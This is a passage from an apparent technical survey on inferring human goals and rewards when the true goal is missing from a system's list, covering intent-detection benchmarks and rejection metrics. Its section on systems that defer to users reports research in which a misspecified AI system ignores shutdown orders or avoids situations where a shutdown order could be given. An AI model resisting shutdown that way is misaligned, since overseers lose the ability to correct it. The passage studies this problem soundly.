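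Getting β wrong is harmless here because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward. If the learner assumes a β twice the real one, it infers rewards half as large, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Errors about the discount rate are more serious. This rate determines how much less a person values a reward that comes one step later. In 2022, Skalse and Abate supposed that a small error in it would produce a similar reward function, but left the question open. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), showed that this is not guaranteed. It measured the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. For the standard models, even the smallest error in the discount rate can leave the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more, which means the standardised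 rewards are at least 60 degrees apart.

Suppose the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.90, and we assign any number Φ to each state and add 0.90·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. At a rate of 0.90, these additions cancel along any path, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, so they don't affect behaviour and observing behaviour cannot rule them out. If the person's real rate is 0.91, the additions leave −0.01·Φ(next state) at every step. Where Φ is 1,000, that is a penalty of 10, which would outweigh a real reward of 1.

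The 2024 paper proves a similar result for errors about how actions change the world. It also shows that, for any continuous behaviour model, a tiny change in observed behaviour can correspond to a large change in reward. For example, someone who barely prefers tea and someone who barely prefers coffee act almost identically but have opposite preferences.

These are worst-case results, and some of the worst cases matter little. The distance measure ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts confusing the two nearly indifferent drinkers as a complete reversal, even though neither would much mind getting the wrong drink. The discount example requires very large values of Φ, which a learner that favours simple reward functions might never infer. The theorems rule out a general guarantee but don't establish how often such errors occur in practice.

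Restricting the set of possible rewards can remove some of the bad cases. Skalse and Abate (2022) point out that if only one transition between states can earn a reward, a wrong discount rate no longer changes which policies are optimal. But this requires the true reward to be in the restricted set, as they note in 2024. A designer who narrows the set to make inference more reliable may therefore exclude the true reward more often.

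### Options the person never had

The learner also has to assume which options a person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

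With only one option, the Boltzmann model gives the purchase a probability of 1 under every reward function, so the purchase is no evidence of what the shopper likes. If the robot assumes there was a second option, the purchase is more probable under reward functions that favour the flashy bag than under those that don't, so the robot treats it as evidence that the shopper likes the flashy bag.

Freedman and colleagues measured the effect in four simulated grids, each 20 by 20 squares, with patches of lava and a goal square in one corner. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set of options, and the robot inferred how much the person cared about lava and about time. The robot's hypotheses always included the true reward function, but it was wrong about which routes the person could take. The researchers ran 24 trials for each kind of error and measured regret, the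 reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. For scale, reaching the goal square was worth 2.

| The robot's assumed options | Who had the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Both | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options and some extra ones | Both | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's options and some extra ones | Both | −0.001 |
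| All of the person's options and some extra ones | Only the robot's list | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's options and some extra ones | Only the robot's list | 2.059 |

Negative regret means the error happened to help. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's options with the robot's turns one kind of error into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero when the original and swapped arrangements are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set.

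The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, the person had only two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list included that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the person's other option. The robot inferred that the person wanted a long route with as much lava as possible. If the list had contained the person's other route, at least one option would have been worse than the chosen one. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards assuming too many options.

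A fairly natural misunderstanding can also cause regret. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed they had also considered one that avoided both the lava and the goal. The robot's mistake about that one route led to a regret of 0.666.

### Systems that defer to their users

If a system has inferred the wrong goal, its user might still be able to correct it by giving an order. An order is evidence about what the user wants, so a robot that is unsure about the user's preferences has a reason to obey. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers preferences from orders and then takes the action that looks best under its estimate. If the user sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model is correct, the best such robot does better overall than one that always obeys.

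A robot may be unable to follow an order when its reward formula lacks a feature the person cares about. It can follow the order only if some setting of the formula's weights makes the ordered action the best one. Suppose a robotic wheelchair considers only travel time and can take routes of 10, 15 or 20 minutes. Its user orders the 15-minute route because it goes through a park. A weight that favors short trips makes the 10-minute route best, and one that favors long trips makes the 20-minute route best. A weight of zero makes all three tie, so no weight makes the park route the single best choice. Repeating the order does not help, because it only changes the wheelchair's estimate of the weight, and no value of that weight can account for the order.

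In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than those with exactly the right ones, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer too many features to too few.

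They also proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks how often its own inference method would have followed a first order. A robot that picks the weights that make the orders most likely should nearly always follow a first order if its features are adequate. If it would often have refused, it keeps obeying after that period. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when no features were missing.

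Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined orders to shut down. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) models a person and a system that share a reward function only the person knows. In Carey's game, the system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus, so the system calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

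A faulty system takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ, because it rates that action above the safe one for both values of θ. In the 5% of cases where the system is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the other cases can add. Adding a shutdown option worth 0 does not help, because the faulty system still assigns continuing an expected value of at least 2.

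In Carey's example, the system has a sign wrong instead of missing a feature, but it again disobeys the order because none of its available hypotheses makes obeying look best. Earlier theorems favouring such systems assumed a correct posterior. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL system does shut down on request. These include the system knowing what the person has observed and the person never requesting an unnecessary shutdown.

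Milli and colleagues' check also misses some errors. Carey describes a system that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's choices perfectly during the trial period, then always performs the bad version afterwards. Carey argues for a small, separately verified module that can shut the system down even if the rest of the system is wrong. In the game, hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order raises the achievable average to 0.9, but the benefit can disappear if the system can avoid the states in which the order can be given.

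### When a wrong goal does no harm

A wrong goal does no harm if it leads to the same action as the true one. In the blocks example, the shortest plans for SAD and BAD begin with the same six actions, so a robot that carried out the next step for SAD when the true goal was BAD would act correctly six times before making a mistake. Similarly, in Anschel and Keren's traffic data, vehicles on a roundabout follow the same arc until they exit. A driver waiting to enter needs to know whether an approaching car will exit before reaching them, but confusing two later exits makes no difference.

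The earlier formula for real accuracy counts correct goals, so it can understate how often a system acts correctly. Let h be the share of out-of-set cases in which the chosen goal still calls for the right action. Then:

share of correct actions = (1 − q) × in-set accuracy + q × h

If 20% of users have a goal that is missing from the set (q = 0.2), and the system still acts correctly for half of them (h = 0.5), then with 90% accuracy on listed goals it acts correctly for 82% of all users. That compares with 72% if every missing goal led to a wrong action. The true figure could be higher, because some errors on listed goals are also harmless. A test that records only goal labels cannot measure h.

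Freedman and colleagues found some evidence that wrong beliefs are often harmless. The median regret was zero for every kind of error they tested, including the one whose average regret was 2.059. Most of the damage came from a few cases, and the highest regret was 24.7. However, the robot's hypotheses always included the true reward function, so these results do not show how often a missing goal would be harmless.

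The value of h is likely to be higher when a system has few possible actions, so that many goals call for each one, when it can revise its answer before the plans diverge, and when it uses the inferred goal only in the setting where it observed the person. In Skalse and Abate's terms, two reward functions are interchangeable for choosing the best action if they have the same optimal policies. They still share those policies if the agent starts from a different place, but may not if the discount rate or the effects of actions change. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows that none of the standard behaviour models can guarantee the right optimal policies after such a change, even when the model is correct.

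Suppose a person walks to the shops through a park because they like parks, and the park route is also the shortest. A system that considers only walking time will infer that they want to save time, and its directions will suit them in their home town. If the person moves to a town where the park route takes five minutes longer, the system will send them along the main road.

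## Building a test that includes goals outside the set

A designer who wants a realistic test has to start with a record of what people ask for, to get a value for q, the out-of-set rate. The test also needs cases whose goal is missing from the set, and a way to score systems capable of *rejection*, which means answering "none of these" instead of choosing a listed goal.

### Estimating q from a log

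If the designer fixed the list before looking at the log, they can estimate q by labeling a random sample of requests by hand and calculating the share that matches nothing on the list. This doesn't work if the designer built the list from the same log. Every request in the log then has its label on the list, so the estimate is q = 0, even though future users will probably ask for something new.

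The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next request will have a new label. It divides the number of labels that occur exactly once by the number of labelled requests. If 1,000 labelled requests include 40 labels that occur exactly once, the chance is about 40/1,000, or 4%.

The reason is that if one request is removed from the log, its label will be missing from the other 999 only if it occurred once. Repeating this for every request shows that 40 of the 1,000 would have had labels missing from a list built from the rest. Alan Turing devised the estimate while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good later forgot the details.

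Chang and colleagues also give a 95% confidence interval. Write n for the number of requests, f₁ for the number of labels seen once and f₂ for the number seen twice:

f₁/n ± 1.96·√(f₁ + 2·f₂)/n

If 12 labels occur twice, the square root is √64 = 8, and the interval runs from 2.4% to 5.6%.

A designer may prefer to list only labels that occur at least twice. The estimate of q then becomes (f₁ + 2·f₂)/n, or 6.4% in this example. The reasoning is the same, except that the label of a request removed from the log is now missing from the list if it occurred once or twice in the full log.

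The estimate depends on how finely the annotators divide goals. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) apply Good-Turing reasoning to the conditions a system encounters in use. They split 14 activities recorded by wearable motion sensors into 78 categories, based on the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The estimated share of poorly covered conditions rose, although the recordings were the same. A chatbot designer can likewise use one label for all delivery questions or separate labels for delivery dates, charges and areas. A sensible rule is to separate two requests only if the system should respond to them differently.

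Inconsistent wording has a similar effect. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that counting paraphrases as separate labels inflates the number of labels seen only once, so its curves are upper bounds. If 10 of the 40 labels in the example were paraphrases of common ones, the estimate would fall to 3%.

The method also assumes that requests are independent draws from the population the system will serve. If one customer writes five times about the same odd problem, a label that should count as rare looks common, and the estimate is too low. A log from an ordinary month is also of little use for predicting the questions customers will ask during a lockdown.

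Small values of q are hard to estimate accurately even when these assumptions hold. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate at about 0.61/n, which corresponds to a typical error of 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 requests. An error of that size could make an estimate of 1% useless, though it would hardly matter if q were 40%. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can guarantee a small error relative to the true value for every possible distribution, although Good-Turing achieves a small relative error for some distributions with a long tail of rare labels.

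### Evidence from chatbots and AI assistants

The best direct evidence on q comes from customer-service chatbots. In *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) collected the first messages that real users sent to three live chatbots over 15 days. The chatbots served a mattress seller (SOFMattress), a fitness supplement seller (Curekart) and an online gaming company (Powerplay11). Annotators matched each message to one of the chatbot's intents or marked it as out of scope.

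| Chatbot | Intents | Test messages | Out of scope (q) | Best in-scope accuracy | Real accuracy if it always answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 21 | 397 | 42% | 73.5% | 43% |
| Curekart | 28 | 991 | 54% | 84.0% | 38% |
| Powerplay11 | 59 | 983 | 72% | 66.5% | 19% |

The last column is in-scope accuracy multiplied by 1 − q. The in-scope figures come from the best of five systems for each chatbot, with a confidence threshold so low that the systems rejected very little. For the gaming chatbot, a closed-set evaluation would report 66.5% accuracy for a system that was right about fewer than one message in five.

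These values of q probably overestimate how often a user's goal was missing from the list. Arora and colleagues marked a message as out of scope if it mixed languages or used a non-Latin script, even if it asked about something on the list. Two annotators also agreed on only 73% to 80% of messages, partly because some intents overlapped, and domain experts settled the disagreements. But these problems would have to be very large to bring q down to a few per cent.

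Researchers sort conversations with general-purpose assistants into categories, even though these assistants have no fixed list of intents. In *Commercial Intent in Human-AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) found that 28% of 725,219 chatbot records were labeled "other" in a scheme with seven intents. Tannenbaum works for a company that sells website sales agents, and used existing labels without checking their accuracy. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) used a different scheme and found "Other Topics" in 9% to 11% of conversations in three public collections.

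The size of an "other" category is a poor substitute for q, because broad categories can absorb unplanned goals. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They sorted the conversations with OpenAI's 24-category scheme and also used a program to group them by topic without a fixed list. The second method revealed local uses, such as religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, that the OpenAI scheme had folded into generic categories. One of these, "Practical Guidance", covers both a question about symptoms and a question about religious practice. If an assistant had to respond differently to the two, it would need a separate goal for each, and one could be missing even if the "other" share were low.

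### Making cases with a missing goal

The simplest way to create an out-of-set case is to delete the true destination from the list, as Anschel and Keren do. The designer still knows the true goal and can run the same recorded actions with and without that goal on the list, so any difference in the system's confidence comes from the list. Deleting a goal also shortens the list, which can raise confidence by itself, so the designer can keep the length constant by replacing the goal with an implausible one.

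In inverse reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to delete a feature from the reward formula while the demonstrator still cares about it. As with a deleted destination, the designer had already thought of the missing feature. Real users also have goals that the designer never considered, and those may be quite different.

For text, researchers often hide a share of the intents. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) treats 25%, 50% or 75% of a dataset's intents as known and the rest as unknown, and repeats each experiment five times. This takes little work and can be done with any labelled dataset, but researchers then choose q rather than measure it. If every intent has the same number of test messages, keeping 25% of the intents makes q 75%.

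Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, also caution that hidden intents form a few coherent groups, which in earlier experiments differed substantially from the remaining intents. Users who only partly understand what a system can do send a much wider range of messages, many of which resemble supported requests.

They therefore collected out-of-scope messages separately for their dataset, CLINC150. It covers 150 intents in 10 domains, including banking, travel and cooking:

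| | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 15,000 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 22,500 |
| Out of scope | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Crowd workers wrote the messages. For in-scope messages, the researchers asked them to rephrase a request or to say what they would ask an assistant in a given situation. Some of the responses matched none of the 150 intents and were used as out-of-scope messages. Workers wrote other out-of-scope messages in response to new prompts based on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, with at most four messages from each prompt. The researchers also kept each worker's in-scope messages within a single split, so that a system could not benefit from being trained and tested on the same person's phrasing.

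The resulting messages are close in style to the supported ones. For example, "Create a contact labeled mom" is out of scope, while asking the assistant to text mom is in scope. But the messages were written by paid workers responding to prompts, not by customers with problems to solve. Arora and colleagues note that systems had scored above 90% on in-scope messages in CLINC150, well above the best results in their own table. Tests built from crowd-written messages can therefore overstate in-set accuracy and leave q unknown.

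In the CLINC150 test set, q is 1,000/5,500, or 18%, because of how many messages the researchers chose to collect. Later studies changed this figure. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) tested single domains of 15 intents against the same out-of-scope messages. With 30 test messages per intent, q rises to 1,000/1,450, or 69%. According to *Agentic Clustering* (2026), two earlier papers on grouping messages with language models dropped the out-of-scope cases, which made q zero. A result "on CLINC150" can therefore come from a closed-set evaluation or from a test in which most messages are out of scope.

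### Near misses and wrong labels

Suppose the bank's assistant from earlier, which can check a balance, transfer money or report a lost card, receives two requests it does not support, "will it rain tomorrow?" and "my card expires next week". The second is harder to reject. A classifier trained only on the three supported intents learns which words distinguish them from one another, and "my card" is strong evidence for a lost card rather than a balance check or a transfer. The classifier has seen no examples of messages about cards that fit none of the three.

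This happened with the mattress seller's chatbot. Users asked how the company would deliver during the Covid-19 lockdown, a question that none of the chatbot's intents covered. Arora and colleagues list the errors of four chatbot platforms, and all four assigned the question to the intent for checking whether the company delivers to a given postcode. The training examples for that intent included "Will you be able to deliver here".

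A test made only of unrelated messages would miss this weakness. One remedy is to hide some intents from the same domain, as *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) does. For the mattress chatbot, it hides six intents, including questions about warranties and late deliveries, while related intents stay on the list. A designer should report results for same-domain and unrelated messages separately, because an average depends on how many of each the test contains.

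Near misses in goal recognition are also harder to detect because the evidence arrives gradually. In the blocks example, any method that detects during the first six actions that an agent is spelling the unlisted word BAD will also reject agents who are spelling SAD. A test should therefore report detection separately for each share of the plan the system has seen, and a low early score may be the best possible.

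Near misses are also the cases annotators are most likely to mislabel. When Larson and colleagues wrote prompts meant to produce out-of-scope messages, only about 69% of the messages were out of scope, and identifying the rest took expert knowledge of all 150 intents. If they had labelled every message out of scope, a perfect detector would have seemed to miss about 31% of them.

Even a much lower error rate can matter. Suppose 10% of the messages labelled as out of scope are really in scope. One detector rejects 90% of true out-of-scope messages, another rejects 60%, and both wrongly reject 5% of in-scope ones. Their measured detection rates would be 81.5% and 54.5%, so the gap would shrink from 30 points to 27. Labelling all mixed-language messages as out of scope can be worse, because it penalises better systems. A multilingual model that correctly answered a mixed-language question about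 mattress prices would score lower on that message than an English-only classifier that rejected it.

### New goals that somebody announces

Some research on goal recognition already allows the list of goals to change. In *ODGR*, Shamir, Taylor and colleagues (2024) define *online dynamic goal recognition*, in which new sets of goals arrive while the system is in use. In their example, a researcher has a day off from a conference in Massachusetts. An observer might first want to know which town the researcher is heading for, then which attraction there, and then which exhibition inside a museum. Each stage has a new list of goals, but the environment and the possible actions stay the same.

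Many learning-based methods train a separate model of behaviour for each goal, which takes too long to repeat for every new list of goals. *GRAML* instead learns in advance how to compare action sequences, so a new goal needs only one example sequence. In the simulated parking task, the version that generates its own examples adapted to a new list in 36 seconds, while a method that trains a model for each goal needed ten hours for a list of five. Given a random 30% or more of the agent's steps, that version of *GRAML* identified the right goal 84% to 89% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 43% when it was given only the first 30%.

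These are good results on goals absent from training, but every goal was on the list before the agent moved. The definition requires the answer to come from the current list. In the *GRAML* experiments, each list had between three and nine goals, and the agent pursued each in turn. Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025), in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, turned this design into a public benchmark that also builds its recognition problems from the goals on the current list. Elhadad and Mirsky (2025), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, extended the definition to environments that also change, but still selected the best goal from the list supplied.

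The *GRAML* paper's example of a kitchen robot shows what this leaves out. The robot infers which recipe from a book a person is cooking. When someone adds a recipe to the book, the robot has to learn what cooking it looks like. But nobody updates the book when the cook improvises, so the robot has to detect that the cook's actions fit none of the recipes. A method can learn well from new examples and still fail at this second task because it matches every sequence of actions to the nearest known goal, however distant.

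A designer could test this with a small change to the benchmark, by announcing all but one of the goals and having the agent pursue the one left out. *GRAML* already calculates a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of sequences, so the designer could check whether the highest similarity is lower when the true goal is missing from the announced goals.

### Scoring the detector

Most detectors give each case a novelty score, and the system rejects cases whose score is above a threshold. The *detection rate*, also called out-of-scope recall, is the share of out-of-set cases that the system rejects. The *false alarm rate* is the share of in-set cases that it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

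Suppose two out-of-set cases have novelty scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three in-set cases have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random out-of-set case scores higher than a random in-set one. The out-of-set case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. A detector that guessed would average 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1.

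AUROC does not depend on q or on a choice of threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors across datasets. But a deployed system has to use a particular threshold, and AUROC also counts performance at thresholds nobody would choose. An alternative is to fix the detection rate, often at 95%, and report the false alarm rate at that threshold. In the small example, catching both out-of-set cases requires a threshold just below 0.6, which also rejects one of the three in-set cases, for a false alarm rate of 33%.

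F1 on the out-of-scope class combines the detection rate with precision, the share of rejected cases that really were out of scope:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Unlike AUROC, F1 changes with q. The table shows a detector with a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, alongside a program that rejects every message:

| q | F1 of the detector | F1 of rejecting everything |
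|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21% | 4% |
| 20% | 67% | 33% |
| 72% | 81% | 84% |

At the gaming chatbot's q of 72%, the useless program gets the higher F1. Overall accuracy has a similar problem. Arora and colleagues report a best accuracy in the low 70s on each of their three datasets, but rejecting every message in the gaming data would score 72%. They also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives no credit for always returning the same answer. The best systems scored between 0.4 and 0.6 out of a maximum of 1, so they were doing something useful that accuracy alone could not show.

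Which system is better can also depend on q. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) compared two methods on the gaming data in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*. The first rejected 95% of out-of-scope messages but was right about only 41% of in-scope ones. The second rejected 75% and was right about 56%. If in-scope accuracy counts false alarms as errors, the first method has the higher overall accuracy when q is above about 42%. Its overall accuracy would be 80% at q = 72%, compared with 69% for the second method, and 52% at q = 20%, compared with 60%. Zaera and colleagues argue that the first method's low in-scope accuracy limits its practical use, which is true for most values of q but not obviously for this chatbot's.

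Authors should therefore report the detection rate, the false alarm rate and in-set accuracy separately, so that readers can calculate the result for their own q. They should also explain how they chose the threshold. Larson and colleagues set theirs on validation data, whereas Arora and colleagues tried nine thresholds on the test data to show the best that each system could achieve. A result obtained by tuning on the test data is an upper limit, because a designer cannot tune a threshold on messages that users have not sent yet.

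### When rejection is worth it

Adding a detector helps with out-of-set cases but costs some correct answers on the others. Write a for in-set accuracy, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate. If false alarms are equally likely whether the system's answer would have been right or wrong, then:

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × a × (1 − f) + q × d

This measure counts a rejection as correct when the true goal is missing and as an error when it is listed. If a = 90%, d = 70%, f = 10%, and 200 of 1,000 users have a missing goal (q = 0.2), the detector wrongly rejects 80 of the 800 users whose goal is listed. The system answers the other 720 and is right about 648. It correctly rejects 140 of the 200 users whose goal is missing. In total it is right about 788 users, or 78.8%, compared with 72% if it always answered.

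If only 20 of the 1,000 users have a missing goal (q = 0.02), the same detector does harm. It catches 14 of them but wrongly rejects 98 others, and overall accuracy falls from 88.2% to 80.8%. The two effects cancel out when:

q = a × f / (a × f + d) = 0.09 / 0.79 ≈ 0.11

A designer who expects q to be below 11% should leave this detector out or raise its threshold. If a higher threshold lowered the detection rate to 40% and the false alarm rate to 1%, the break-even point would fall to about 2%, so the detector would do almost no harm at q = 0.02.

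The assumption about false alarms is probably pessimistic, since a system is often unsure about the same cases that it gets wrong. If every false alarm fell on a wrong answer, rejection would not reduce accuracy and would be worthwhile at any q above zero. If every false alarm removed a right answer, the break-even point would be 12.5%. Zaera and colleagues found that, depending on the threshold, their uncertainty score flagged between 40% and 88% of the in-scope messages that their classifier got wrong on the supplements data. A test can show how many false alarms removed right answers by recording what the system would have answered in each case it rejected.

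Accuracy also treats all errors as equally bad. Larson and colleagues argue that missing an out-of-scope message is worse than a false alarm, because the user gets a completely wrong response. After a false alarm, the system can ask the user to rephrase or explain what it supports. Suppose a wrong answer costs k times as much as a false alarm, and a correct rejection costs nothing. Rejection then breaks even when:

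q / (1 − q) = f × (1 − (1 − a) × k) / (d × k)

| Cost of a wrong answer, compared with a false alarm (k) | Break-even q |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 21% |
| The same | 11% |
| Twice as much | 5.4% |
| Five times as much | 1.4% |
| Ten times as much | 0% |

If a wrong response is ten times as bad as a needless one, even rejecting users at random would break even, because one in ten in-set answers is wrong. Harmless errors raise the break-even point. If wrong and needless responses are equally bad, but half of the users with a missing goal would have received the right action anyway (h = 0.5), rejection breaks even at about 20%.

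For the three chatbots in *HINT3*, q is far above all of these values, so even a mediocre detector would help them. For the log with 40 labels seen once, the estimate of q was 4%, with an interval from 2.4% to 5.6%. The detector would be worth using there if a wrong answer were five times as bad as a false alarm, but not if the two were equally bad. If a wrong answer were twice as bad, the break-even point would be 5.4%, which is just inside the interval, so the designer would need to label more requests to be sure.

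## Detecting an unknown goal from actions and demonstrations

A system that can answer "none of these" needs a score for how well each listed goal explains a person's behaviour. The posterior lacks this information because it is normalised over the listed goals. For actions and demonstrations, the most developed alternative is to estimate β, the parameter of the Boltzmann choice model that controls how reliably a person chooses actions that serve their goal. If someone seems to act almost at random whichever listed goal the system assumes, their real goal may be missing from the list.

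### Estimating β together with the goal

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot infer β together with the person's reward function, instead of fixing β in advance. They call the estimate *situational confidence* because it measures how well the robot's available hypotheses explain what the person is doing.

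When the robot learns from demonstrations, it keeps a probability for every pairing of a reward function with a value of β. There are 171 pairs, formed from 19 reward functions that weight three features in different proportions and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. After each demonstration, the robot multiplies each pair's probability by the likelihood of the demonstrated path under that pair, then normalises the probabilities.

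The probabilities still sum to one, but when no reward function explains the path, probability moves to the pairs with a low β instead of to whichever reward function fits least badly. At β = 0, the model predicts random behaviour, so every reward function gives the path the same likelihood and the demonstration doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the reward.

The robot flags an unknown preference if the most probable β is below a threshold for every reward function. It can then stop and ask, or ignore the input and carry on.

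Setting the threshold requires care because rescaling the rewards can cancel out any change in β. Bobu and colleagues therefore rescale every set of weights to the same length, and they suggest choosing the threshold by running the method on a few simulated paths.

### A formula for shared control

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot and the robot adds movements towards the goal it has inferred. If that goal is wrong, the robot pulls against its user. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) derived a quick estimate of β for this setting.

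The estimate depends on the excess cost of the user's path under a given goal. This is the cost of the path so far, plus the cost of the best way to finish from there, minus the cost of the best path from the start. If costs rise roughly quadratically around the best path, the likelihood of the user's path is proportional to:

β^(tk/2) × exp(−β × excess cost)

Here t is the number of time steps and k is the number of dimensions in each action, such as the joint speeds of an arm. The power of β is there because a more reliable person concentrates probability on paths close to the best one. The exponential lowers the likelihood of paths that are far from it. The logarithm of the whole expression is (tk/2)·log β − β × excess cost. Its slope with respect to β is tk/(2β) − excess cost, and setting that to zero gives the most likely value:

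β = tk / (2 × excess cost)

For a seven-joint arm observed for 20 steps, tk is 140. An excess cost of 35 gives β = 140/70 = 2, and one of 700 gives β = 140/1,400 = 0.1. The excess cost is divided by the number of steps because even a good user's small errors add up over a long path. Zurek and colleagues also add a constant to the excess cost, which keeps β finite when the user follows the best path exactly.

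The robot finds the most likely goal and uses its β to divide control. The user's share is 1/β, up to a maximum of 100%:

| Excess cost | β | User's share of control | Robot's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 35 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 70 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 700 | 0.1 | 100% | 0% |

The robot calculates β for each goal separately, so a goal doesn't look better just because the alternatives are worse. Suppose the two listed goals have excess costs of 700 and 875. With β fixed at 1, the path is e¹⁷⁵ times as likely under the goal with the lower cost, so the robot's belief in that goal rounds to 100%. When the robot instead estimates β for each goal, it gets 0.1 and 0.08, and the user keeps full control.

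Zurek and colleagues found this pattern when they traced an ideal path to a goal that was missing from the robot's list. Belief in one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1, so a rule based on belief would have left the user with no control. Estimates of β stayed low for both listed goals, and the rule based on β would have left the user in charge throughout.

### Tests with demonstrations and corrections

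Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β for the correct weights. When they asked people to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for every set of weights.

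The values of β varied a lot even when the robot had the right feature. The most probable β was about 100 for one good demonstration of avoiding the laptop, but about 1 for all 12 demonstrations together, because two people had brought the cup too close. A designer would have to set the threshold below 1 to avoid rejecting this group's demonstrations as a whole. The study presents the probabilities without choosing a threshold, so it gives no detection rate or false alarm rate.

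People can also teach a robot by pushing it while it moves. The robot must then respond in real time and can't update every pair of weights and β, so it compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. The formula has the same form as for shared control, with excess effort in place of excess cost.

For example, suppose a robot has a feature for height above the table, and a straight downward push of 5 newtons lowers the arm by a certain amount. One person pushes down with 5 newtons and sideways with 1, for a squared force of 26, compared with 25 for the straight push. Another pushes down with 5 newtons and sideways with 12, for a squared force of 169. The excess effort is 1 for the nearly straight push and 144 for the sideways one, so β is 144 times lower for the sideways push. That person probably wanted something other than a lower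 arm. (The real method uses the turning forces on the arm's joints.)

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 other people, who each corrected the arm's distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during this study. Afterwards, they varied which features the robot had and calculated β for the same recorded pushes. β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). The researchers used these recordings to estimate how likely a given β is with and without the relevant feature.

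In a further study, 12 people corrected a robot that did learn. It either carried a cup too high above the table or held it at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks it lacked the feature it needed. One version learned fully from every push, while the other estimated β and learned less when a push was probably about something else. The researchers measured regret as the difference between the features of the robot's path and those of the ideal path.

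Estimating β lowered regret when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001) and made no detectable difference when the robot had it (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes to the robot's behaviour (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot without a feature for the cup's angle still can't learn to keep the cup upright, and estimating β only helps it avoid learning something false about the table.

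The result for known features is encouraging, but a study of 12 people could miss a modest loss. The calibration also made the test easier than real use would be, because both kinds of correction in the user study, to height and to the cup's angle, had appeared in the recordings used to set the expected values of β. The study doesn't show how well those values would work for a preference the designers had never considered. The 2018 paper by Bobu and colleagues, which introduced the method for corrections, reports the same recordings and user study, so it isn't an independent replication.

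### Tests with people steering an arm

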